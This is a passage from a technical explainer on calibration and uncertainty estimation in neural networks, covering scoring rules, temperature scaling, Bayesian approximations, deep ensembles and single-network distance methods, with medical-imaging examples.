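The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. With q = 0.7, exaggerating the probability from 0.7 to 1 raises the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, the same exaggeration would lower the average from 0.42 to 0.30.

The two terms also separate calibration from usefulness. The first is the calibration error, and the second, often called refinement error, falls as the model sorts patients into groups with rates closer to 0 or 1. The base-rate model has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.09, while the model that gives 0.02 and 0.82 scores 0.032. If the second model were overconfident and gave its 100 high-risk patients 0.98 instead of 0.82, its Brier score would rise only to 0.035. That is still far better than the base-rate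 model's score, although the base-rate model would have the lower calibration error.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a model gives a patient with cancer a 0.01 probability of having the disease. The Brier penalty is 0.98, and lowering the probability to 0.001 barely changes it. The same change raises the log loss from 4.6 to 6.9, and at a probability of zero the log loss is infinite. This suits a hospital that wants to penalize confident misses heavily, but a few extreme predictions can dominate the average.

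The ranking of models depends on the measure, because each measure captures something different. Zhao and colleagues compared 11 pretrained networks with older methods on 160 classification datasets. The network LimiX-2 had the best average rank for accuracy, TabPFN version 3.5 for the Brier score, and Causilo for ECE. Developers who report only one of these measures can easily pick the one that favors their model.

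### Measuring the ranking

If a hospital sends doubtful scans to a radiologist, the network's errors need to be among them. The AUROC for detecting errors is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half.

The 100 predictions in the table above contain 28 errors and 72 correct answers. In 38% of the pairs of an error and a correct answer, the error has a confidence of 0.65 and the correct answer has 0.95, which is the right order. Another 48% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the developers corrected the two confidence levels to 0.80 and 0.60, the ECE would fall to zero and the AUROC would still be 0.62.

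The same calculation applies to other pairs, such as an unfamiliar and a familiar image or, commonly in medicine, a sick and a healthy patient. A high AUROC on one comparison doesn't guarantee a high AUROC on another, so a reported value means little unless the reader knows which pairs it covers.

Even for detecting errors, AUROC is a poor way to choose between networks of different accuracy. A weak network may make many obvious mistakes, all with low confidence, and get a higher AUROC than a strong network whose few mistakes are subtle. The risk-coverage curve avoids this problem because it also accounts for how many errors each network makes. To draw it, developers let the network answer only its most confident cases and plot the error rate among them (the risk) against the share of cases it answers (the coverage). Coverage has a different meaning for intervals.

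In the example, the network has an error rate of 28% if it answers all 100 cases, and 20% if it answers only the 60 most confident and leaves the other 40 to the radiologist. A perfect ranking would put all 28 errors last, so the network could answer 72 cases without a mistake. A random ranking would leave the error rate at about 28% however many cases the network answered.

The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so it can look good even when the network is badly calibrated. But anyone who took the confidence at face value and set the threshold at 0.95 would expect an error rate of 5% and get 20%.

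### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. Take a scan with logits of 4, 1 and 0:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Because T is positive, the logits stay in the same order, so the top answer and the accuracy don't change. Developers usually choose the T with the lowest log loss on labelled scans held out from training, and they don't need to retrain the network.

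For the 100 scans in the earlier example, assuming two possible answers, a temperature of 2 lowers the 0.95 confidence to 0.81 and the 0.65 confidence to 0.58. The ECE drops from 0.11 to 0.02. It doesn't reach zero because a single temperature can't fit both groups exactly.

Dong's statement that temperature scaling can't improve the ranking of uncertainty is strictly true only with two possible answers. With three, a scan with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a higher top probability than one with logits of 2, 0 and −10 (0.91 against 0.88), but at T = 2 the order reverses (0.69 against 0.73). The developers choose T to correct the probabilities, so any improvement in the ranking is accidental.

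### From overconfident to underconfident image networks

The method became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reported that image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident. In the paper's tests, temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, beat more elaborate corrections. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) reported that newer designs such as vision transformers were both more accurate and better calibrated, which suggested that better architectures alone might solve the problem.

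Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that this trend did not continue. They tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The three newest were the most accurate but had higher calibration errors, this time because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for instance, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer.

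Temperature scaling reversed their order, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the transformer's to 0.021. The raw ECE is therefore a poor guide to how good a network's probabilities will be after a simple correction. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the architecture, the large pretraining datasets or the techniques against overfitting may have caused the underconfidence, but they did not run the experiments that would separate these possible causes.

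The results were different when Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to medical images: breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and retinal scans. ConvNeXt and the older ResNet, both built on convolutions (filters that detect local patterns), were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Recalibration helped about as much on the skin lesion photographs as on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three datasets.

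Flexible corrections such as isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, had beaten temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on the medical images. The breast dataset has only 780 images, which leaves few for fitting a flexible curve, but this can't fully explain the result because the retinal dataset has more than 109,000. A hospital would therefore do better to test several corrections on its own scans than to use the one that did best on ImageNet. Any correction also depends on future scans resembling the ones used to fit it.

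### Recalibrating tabular models

Many medical predictions are made from tables of measurements rather than images, and temperature scaling has a weaker record on such data. When there are two possible answers, it can't change a probability of 0.5, because the logit is zero. This limits its usefulness when a model's probabilities are all too high or all too low. For instance, giving the rare class more weight in training tends to raise all of its predicted probabilities. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling failed on decision-tree models trained this way to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models tested.

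Adding a constant to the scaled logit removes this limitation. On 104 two-class tabular datasets, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that this worked noticeably better than temperature scaling, and that a quadratic curve worked better still when there were enough labelled examples to fit it. Berta and colleagues also found, in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, that smooth corrections worked better than those that sort predictions into bins.

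Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five corrections, some of which produced large average gains. Venn–Abers prediction, a method related to isotonic regression, reduced log loss by 14% on average, and beta calibration, which fits a flexible smooth curve, reduced it by nearly as much. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, reduced it by about 10% on average but improved only half of the individual cases. A few large reductions seem to account for much of these averages.

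Strong models often got worse after correction. TabICL, a pretrained network similar to TabPFN, had the best log loss before any correction and ranked ahead of its corrected versions. The corrections may not be the only cause, because fitting them used labelled examples that could otherwise have trained the model. The AUROC, which here measures how well a model separates the two classes, changed by less than one percentage point on average.

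Isotonic regression can look good or bad depending on the score used. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, it lowered the average Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised the average log loss, probably because its fitted curve can reach exactly 0 or 1, where one wrong prediction has an enormous log loss. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, which recommends the method, judged it by ECE and the Brier score.

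Correcting a model's probabilities also can't add information the model lacks. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN and several rivals to numerical summaries of images and text. Temperature scaling lowered the rivals' ECE to the level of the uncorrected TabPFN, but their log loss remained higher, so they were still worse at separating the cases.

### Calibrating a network during training

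All these corrections leave the trained network unchanged. Another approach is to prevent overconfidence during training. *h-calibration* (2025) surveys research that links overconfidence to overfitting. A network that already classifies every training scan correctly can reduce its log loss further by pushing the probabilities towards 1, whether or not new scans justify such confidence. Common remedies penalise high confidence or reward high entropy, but they require retraining the network and can make it less accurate.

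Jeonghwan Cheon, Se-Bum Paik and their team at KAIST, a South Korean university, look for the cause even earlier, in the random weights a network has before training. They published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. According to KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), the team fed random data to untrained networks and found high confidence in the outputs, although the networks had learned nothing. The researchers argue that this initial bias persists through training.

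Their remedy is a short warm-up in which the network trains on random noise before training on real data. The idea comes from the brain, where spontaneous activity shapes neural circuits before birth. After the warm-up, confidence was close to chance, which would be 0.1 for a network with ten possible answers. This result is plausible if the noise images carry random labels, because nothing in an image then helps to predict its label. Under a proper scoring rule, the lowest expected penalty then comes from predicting each class with a probability equal to its base rate.

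KAIST reports that, after the warm-up, confidence stayed closer to accuracy during ordinary training, and that the finished networks gave lower confidence to unfamiliar inputs and were better at detecting them. If so, the warm-up has a benefit that temperature scaling lacks, since dividing the logits by a constant doesn't fix overconfidence far from the training data. But KAIST's announcement gives no figures for these improvements and compares the warm-up only with conventional starting weights. A developer deciding whether to retrain a network would also want to know how much the warm-up adds when both versions use temperature scaling.

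## Disagreement among many plausible networks

The formulas for epistemic uncertainty need several plausible networks to compare, like the four that disagreed about patient B. Bayesian methods draw these networks from the posterior, and deep ensembles get them by repeating the training. Both approaches treat disagreement about a scan among networks that all fit the training data as a sign that the data don't determine the answer, and agreement as a sign that they do. Disagreement is usually a good reason for doubt, but agreement is a much weaker reason for confidence, because the networks learn from the same data and can make the same mistakes.

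### The posterior and the averaged prediction

Bayes' rule defines the posterior over the weights:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here w is a complete setting of the weights and D is the training data. The prior, p(w), is the plausibility of that setting before training. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to all the known diagnoses. The evidence, p(D), is the sum of likelihood times prior over every possible setting, and dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one. A Bayesian neural network keeps the posterior distribution instead of one value for each weight.

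The toy network from earlier has a single weight, the slope w in the logit wx. Suppose w can be 1, 2 or 3, each equally plausible at first. The training data are ten scans with x = 1, of which eight show cancer. A slope of 1 gives each scan a 0.73 probability of cancer, so the likelihood of that slope is 0.73⁸ × 0.27², or 0.0059. The likelihoods for slopes of 2 and 3 are 0.0051 and 0.0015. Dividing each likelihood by their total gives posterior probabilities of 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12.

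The prediction for a new scan is the average over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For a new scan with x = 1, the integral reduces to a sum of three terms, 0.47 × 0.73 + 0.41 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.95, which is 0.82.

The same sum can't be computed for a deep network. Even with only ten candidate values per weight, a network of a million weights has 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possible settings. Real weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral, and no formula gives it directly because the network is a nonlinear function of its weights. Trying settings at random doesn't help, since almost all of them fit the data badly. The good ones form many separate peaks, partly because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions.

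Ordinary training finds only one setting of the weights. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it searches for the most probable setting given the data and a Gaussian prior. To include more of the posterior, researchers have to approximate. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the methods into those that replace the integral with optimisation and those that replace it with sampling.

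### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave every weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. They called the method Bayes by Backprop because it learns both numbers by backpropagation, the usual way of computing how each weight affects the loss. Each training step works like this:

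1. Draw random noise ε for every weight and set the weight to μ + σε.
2. Run a batch of scans through the network and compute the log loss.
3. Add a penalty for the divergence between the current distribution over weights and the prior.
4. Adjust every μ and σ to reduce the total.

The log loss pushes σ down for any weight where noise spoils the predictions. The penalty pulls each weight's distribution towards the prior, so a weight that the data barely constrain stays uncertain. Minimising their sum brings the distribution as close to the true posterior as the family allows, without computing the evidence.

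The method doubles the number of parameters, and Blundell and colleagues report that each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout, another method of preventing overfitting. Their largest network misclassified 1.32% of handwritten digits, compared with 1.36% with dropout and 1.88% with ordinary training. That result depended on using a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian as the prior. With a single Gaussian prior, the error rate was 2.04%, worse than with ordinary training.

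Variational methods also tend to underestimate uncertainty, as Blundell and colleagues acknowledge, partly because a separate Gaussian for each weight can't represent how weights depend on one another. Suppose two measurements are nearly always equal in the training scans. The data then determine the sum of their two weights much more precisely than the difference, so a high value of one weight goes with a low value of the other. If the correlation is −0.9, the best fit with independent Gaussians makes the variance of the difference ten times too small. This hardly affects ordinary patients, whose logits depend on the sum, but for an unusual patient with one high and one low measurement, the logit depends on the difference, and the network greatly underestimates the logit's uncertainty.

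### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. Developers run the same input through the network several times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. They then average the resulting probabilities and measure how much they vary. If the network already uses dropout, the method needs no extra training or storage, only more passes per input.

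Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout as variational inference. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubt this interpretation when developers fix the dropout rate in advance, because any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data. At a fixed rate of 10%, a tenth of the units drop out on average whether the network has seen a hundred training examples or a million, but a real posterior narrows as data accumulate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think it more plausible that dropout averages the predictions of many networks that share weights.

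### Gaussians around a trained network

The Laplace approximation estimates how far each weight in a trained network could move before the fit got noticeably worse. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the log posterior there, so a flatter peak gives a wider Gaussian.

If the toy slope can take any value, with a flat prior, the best fit to the ten scans is 1.39, which reproduces the observed cancer rate of 0.8. The curvature at that point is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the slope's standard deviation is one over the square root of the curvature, or 0.79. With 1,000 scans in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.08.

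For a network with a million weights, the curvature is a matrix with a trillion entries, so in practice developers keep only part of it, often by treating only the last layer as uncertain. A scan then passes through the rest of the network once, and developers repeat or adjust only the small final calculation. Kristiadi and colleagues used this kind of Gaussian to limit confidence far from the data. But it doesn't solve the overlap problem that Pearce and colleagues described, because it too works only from the final layer.

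SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets the Gaussian from the training process instead. Near the end of training, the developers set the learning rate high enough that the weights keep moving around a good region, and record the weights at intervals. The average of these snapshots becomes the centre of the Gaussian, and their spread determines its width and main directions. Samples from this Gaussian serve as the plausible networks. SWAG takes little more computation than one training run, though the developers must store the recorded deviations as well as the average. Like the Laplace approximation, it describes the region around one solution and misses distant solutions.

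### Sampling the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from the posterior without assuming its shape. It moves from one setting of the weights to the next by random steps, chosen so that in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule for accepting a step uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the unknown evidence cancels.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes long steps guided by gradients. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower, gives the particle a random push, and follows its path. The endpoint becomes the next sample if it passes the acceptance test. Each small movement along the path requires a gradient over the whole training set, and one sample can take tens of thousands of gradients.

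Stochastic-gradient methods compute each gradient from a small batch of scans, add random noise to the update, and use the weights visited along the way as samples. This takes little more computation than long ordinary training. But Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, call such methods fundamentally biased, because they usually skip the acceptance test and because the random choice of batches distorts the distribution the chain settles into.

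### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simpler approach, which is to train the network several times, with different random starting weights and a different data order each time, and average the predicted probabilities. Training uses a proper scoring rule such as log loss. They also tried adding training inputs slightly altered to increase the network's loss, but this helped only on some datasets, and most later users leave it out.

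Gawlikowski and colleagues explain that the training runs end in different places because the loss has many local minima. Every network trains on the full training set. Giving each one a random resample instead, as is common with decision trees, made the results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%. Averaging the predictions of two networks reduced it to 20.5%, five to 19.1% and ten to 18.7%, so five networks gave almost 90% of the improvement from ten. In another test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave images of letters to networks trained only on digits. The entropy of the averaged predictions rose with the number of networks, while Monte Carlo dropout still gave highly confident predictions for some of the letters.

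| Method | Training | Storage | Predicting one scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | One run | One network | One pass |
| Bayes by Backprop | One slower run | Twice the parameters | One pass per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | One network | One pass per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | One run, then the last layer's curvature | Slightly more than one network | One pass, plus extra work in the last layer |
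| SWAG | One slightly longer run | The average and the recorded deviations | One pass per sample |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Up to tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample | One network per sample | One pass per sample |
| Ensemble of five | Five runs | Five networks | Five passes |

A hospital can train the five networks at the same time on separate machines, and five passes take little time compared with a radiologist's reading. The extra computation and memory matter more for a very large model or one that must respond within milliseconds, and several variants reduce one or both. Snapshot ensembles save networks at different points of a single training run. In other designs, the members share most of the network but have their own final layers. In BatchEnsemble, the members share each weight matrix, and each member has two short lists of numbers that rescale the matrix's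 rows and columns. For a thousand-by-thousand matrix, this adds 2,000 numbers per member instead of a million. Developers can also distil an ensemble by training one network to reproduce its averaged predictions. Prediction then takes a single pass, but the basic version discards the disagreement, so patients A and B would look identical again.

### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method, deep ensembles, non-Bayesian. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate networks is the true model and uses the data to identify it, while an ensemble combines its members into a model more capable than any one of them. *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (Pintz, Sicking and colleagues, 2022) likewise classes deep ensembles as frequentist, and dropout and variational methods as Bayesian.

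Izmailov and colleagues take the opposite view, which one of them had defended with Andrew Gordon Wilson in 2020. A variational Gaussian usually covers one peak of the posterior, while ensemble members land on several. If the peaks make different predictions, averaging over a few of them may approximate the integral better than describing one peak in detail. Izmailov and colleagues' comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo partly supports this. The predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's as those of a standard stochastic-gradient sampler, and closer than those of standard variational inference.

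In the toy network, an ensemble's disagreement can differ from the width of the posterior. The log loss has a single minimum, so five training runs with different starting points all arrive at a slope of 1.39, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.79. An ensemble's disagreement reflects how many different solutions training can reach, which need not match the posterior's width. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, therefore go too far in writing that a deep ensemble in principle samples from the true posterior. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is more careful and attributes the diversity of ensembles to independent optimisation.

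Whether an ensemble is called Bayesian matters less to a hospital than how well it performs. The label matters when someone uses Bayesian theory to defend the ensemble's estimate, because the theory's guarantees apply to the exact posterior under a correct prior and model.

### How the methods hold up as data shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the comparison that did most to establish deep ensembles as the standard. They trained each method on clean data and tested it under distribution shift, which for photographs meant 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. Their ensembles had ten members. The table gives the ECE across the corrupted versions of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A quarter of the corrupted versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

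| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
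| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling works well while the new images resemble the old ones. Its calibration deteriorates under heavier corruption because the developers chose the temperature on clean images. Ensembles deteriorate much less, and they were also the most accurate. Five networks were enough for most of this advantage, and dropout and variational inference also gained little from more than about five samples.

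The ranking varies across datasets. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger problems, and it failed outright on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements. On those advertisements, the ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its ECE was no better than an ordinary network's (0.100 against 0.097). Temperature scaling made the ordinary network's probabilities slightly worse. Random changes to pixels or advertising categories also only partly resemble the changes that occur in a hospital, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

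An ensemble may do better simply because it is a bigger model. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium and heavy corruption. Abe and colleagues found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a single larger network can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and robustness, but they focused on single networks as accurate as the ensemble. The two results are compatible if accuracy is what brings the better uncertainty estimates, because making a network larger would then help only when it also makes the network more accurate.

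For developers, this means an ensemble is one of several ways to use computation, and a convenient one because it needs no new design. But a larger single network can't distinguish patient A from patient B by disagreement, so a hospital that wants to know the source of the doubt needs more than that.

### What costly sampling revealed

Ensembles and variational methods only approximate the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, run on 512 of Google's specialised processors, to test whether a more exact posterior would do better. They used a small 20-layer image network and 40,960 training photographs from CIFAR-10. Each step required 70,248 gradients over the full training set. They ran three chains of 290 steps and discarded the first 50 steps of each, which took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Ovadia and colleagues trained a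 similar network with 200 passes, so the same computation could train about 300,000 ordinary networks.

Separate chains gave nearly the same spread of values for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test images, which suggests that each chain had explored the range of plausible predictions. The distributions of the weights themselves didn't fully match across chains, so even these samples only approximate the posterior.

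On clean images and film reviews, the Bayesian network was more accurate and had a better log loss than every alternative, including, on the images, an ensemble of 50 networks. It was only slightly better than an ensemble at detecting images of unfamiliar classes (an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.853). On photographs of house numbers, a specialised detector reached 0.991, against 0.881 for the Bayesian network. None of the networks was trained with data augmentation, the usual practice of adding flipped or shifted copies of the training images, so the ensemble was probably weaker than one a developer would deploy.

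On corrupted images, the ranking reversed. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worst of the methods tested, and under heavy corruption even a single ordinary network beat it. This is a problem for the usual argument for Bayesian methods, because people most want them to help with unfamiliar data.

Later in 2021, Izmailov and others developed an explanation based on weights that the training data never constrain. Suppose one corner of every training scan is black. The weights connected to those pixels have no effect on the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random values for them. If a new scanner produces faint noise in that corner, these weights add random amounts to every network's logits. Ordinary training with weight decay would have shrunk them to almost zero. The random weights in the Bayesian network correctly represent uncertainty about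 the corner, but the noise they add to the logits obscures the information from the rest of the scan.

### The cold-posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks predict better with a sharpened posterior. Sharpening means raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, and rescaling it. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one that rescales logits. In the toy example, a T of one half cuts the probability of the steepest slope from 0.12 to 0.04. In Wenzel and colleagues' tests, the standard posterior, at T = 1, did worse than a single ordinary network. This is puzzling because no change to the posterior should have helped if the theory and the model were right.

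Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. On film reviews, the standard posterior had the best accuracy and log loss of all the temperatures they tried, though colder ones had a slightly lower ECE.

Augmentation might call for a colder posterior because flipped and shifted copies add some information, which a likelihood that counts each image once ignores. Sharpening the posterior would compensate for this. With a flat prior, as in the toy example, a T of one half gives exactly the posterior that would follow from seeing every scan twice. Colder posteriors also made the networks more robust to corrupted inputs in Izmailov and colleagues' tests, which fits the explanation about unconstrained weights, since sharpening narrows the prior as well. The results of Bayesian averaging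 can thus depend greatly on model details that developers usually choose for other reasons, though this is little reason to give up on the method.

### Adapters for large models

Sampling the whole posterior, or training five copies, is out of the question for most users of models with billions of weights. Recent work therefore concentrates on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

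W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, for a total of 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. With so few weights, it is practical for developers to estimate a distribution over them or to train ten adapters for the same frozen model.

These methods mostly apply familiar techniques to LoRA adapters. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter, and BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to the adapter's matrix A. Training-Free Bayesianization adds random noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that keeps performance within a set tolerance. ScalaBL learns a distribution over one number per rank, or eight in this example. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) randomly switches the adapter's ranks on and off and averages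 ten such versions.

Training with these methods now takes little extra compute. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that its own method takes 1.23 times as long to train as a standard adapter, compared with 4.19 times for Bayes by Backprop, and that an ensemble needs about three times the peak memory. Running the model adds more compute, since each sample usually needs another pass through all its billions of weights. *BaLoRA* (2026) claims to add no compute when the model runs, because developers can merge the average adapter into the original weights. But the merged model is a single network with fixed weights, so there are no samples whose disagreement can be measured.

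Samplawski and colleagues compared these methods under equal conditions, on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on versions that also accept images. On a standard set of science questions, temperature scaling of an ordinary adapter performed about as well as BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization, with a tenth as many passes through the network. On a set of language puzzles, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores with few training examples, but the scores of all the methods converged as the training set grew.

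Samplawski and colleagues' results on radiology images are closest to the running example. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions about the images from 79% to 89%, but log loss rose from 0.78 to 0.98, which indicates that the model had become more confident in its remaining mistakes. They then added heavy noise to the test images. Ordinary adapters still had low entropy on the questions they got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and Training-Free Bayesianization were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

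The Bayesian methods showed their clearest advantage in active learning, where the model chooses ten new examples to label in each round. All of them except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log loss than the ordinary adapter, and ScalaBL did especially well. Several of the researchers also created ScalaBL, so an independent replication would be welcome. Still, they acknowledge the limits of the whole approach and recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier and has labelled examples for fitting the temperature.

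### When all the networks agree

Suppose a hospital runs five networks that sort scans into two categories, and each misreads 10% of them. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on one scan in 100,000, and a unanimous answer would almost certainly be right. But suppose that 6% of scans mislead every network, and that errors on the remaining scans are independent. The five would then agree on about 82% of all scans, and about 7% of those unanimous answers would be wrong, only three percentage points below the error rate of a single network.

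Networks can share errors because of flaws in their training data. If an old scanner printed a small marker on images from the cancer ward, every network can learn to rely on the marker. If radiologists labelled a rare tumour as benign for years, every network learns the same mistake. Training each network from different starting weights doesn't correct the images or the labels.

A shared architecture has a similar effect. In the toy example, the plausible slopes of 1, 2 and 3 all give a cancer probability above 0.9999 at x = 10, although every training scan had x = 1. They agree because the architecture makes the logit proportional to x whatever the slope, and there were no scans at x = 10 to test whether that holds there. A radial basis function network, whose logits fade to zero far from the data, would give a probability near 0.5 for the same scan.

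Trained networks can also agree on unfamiliar inputs. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their digit-recognition networks on letters, the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. Ovadia and colleagues trained ensembles to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA and then mixed in sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. The ensemble was the best method they tried, but its accuracy stayed below 65% even among predictions with at least 90% confidence. *Trust Issues* (2020), which studied medical records, says in its subtitle that uncertainty estimation "does not enable reliable OOD detection" (OOD means out-of-distribution). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even exact Bayesian averaging comes with no guarantee when the model is wrong about the new data, so a better approximation to the posterior isn't the remedy.

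Low-rank adapters have more in common than separately trained networks do, because they all modify the same frozen model. Samplawski and colleagues found that accuracy on the science questions depended mostly on the knowledge already in the original model. If that model learned a false claim about a disease and the fine-tuning examples don't cover it, ten adapters will probably all repeat it. Their agreement would show only that fine-tuning didn't correct the error.

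More varied networks can expose some of these errors. A hospital could add a network with a different architecture, or one that another hospital trained on its own patients and scanners. It can also use labelled scans to measure how often its networks are wrong when they all agree. The scans should come from the machines and patients that the networks will be used with. The labels should come from biopsies where possible, since a radiologist's reading may contain the same mistake that the networks learned.

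## Estimates from a single network

Running several networks can be too slow for a portable scanner or a system that must answer in real time. As Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an ensemble also keeps any overconfidence all its members share. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate uncertainty from a single network. Some methods measure how far a scan lies from the training data, others train the network to output the amount of evidence behind its answer, and others test how much the answer changes when the scan or the weights are altered slightly.

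### Distance from the training data

The methods below measure distance by comparing features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Pixel values would be a poor basis for this because shifting a scan slightly to one side changes most of them but not the diagnosis.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It replaces the softmax with one score per class:

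K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²)

Here d_c is the distance from the scan's features to the centroid of class c, a running average of that class's training features. The length scale σ sets how fast the score falls. Training pushes the score of the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0.

With σ = 0.1, a scan 0.1 away from the cancer centroid and 0.3 away from the benign one scores 0.61 for cancer and 0.01 for benign. A knee scan 0.4 away from every centroid scores 0.0003 for every class, which a softmax can't produce because its scores must sum to 1.

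However, a low score doesn't always indicate an unfamiliar scan. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that an ambiguous scan halfway between two centroids can also be far from both. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had found that the network can place the centroids of overlapping classes close together, but they offered no formal way to distinguish ambiguous scans from unfamiliar ones.

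### Feature collapse

Distance is only useful if unfamiliar scans have unfamiliar features, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Suppose the network receives the brightness of a shadow and the density of the nearby bone, but only brightness helps predict cancer in the training data. The network can ignore bone density without becoming less accurate on that data. If it does, a patient with an ordinary shadow and an impossible bone density gets the same features as an ordinary patient, so her scan looks familiar.

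This is called feature collapse, and it produces the overlap that Pearce and colleagues blamed for most of the softmax's missed detections. But as van Amersfoort and colleagues note, a network would be right to ignore an abnormal value of something irrelevant, such as the temperature on a distant planet. The labels alone don't show which measurements would matter in a new situation, and forcing a network to track all of them can make it less accurate.

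The usual remedy is to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

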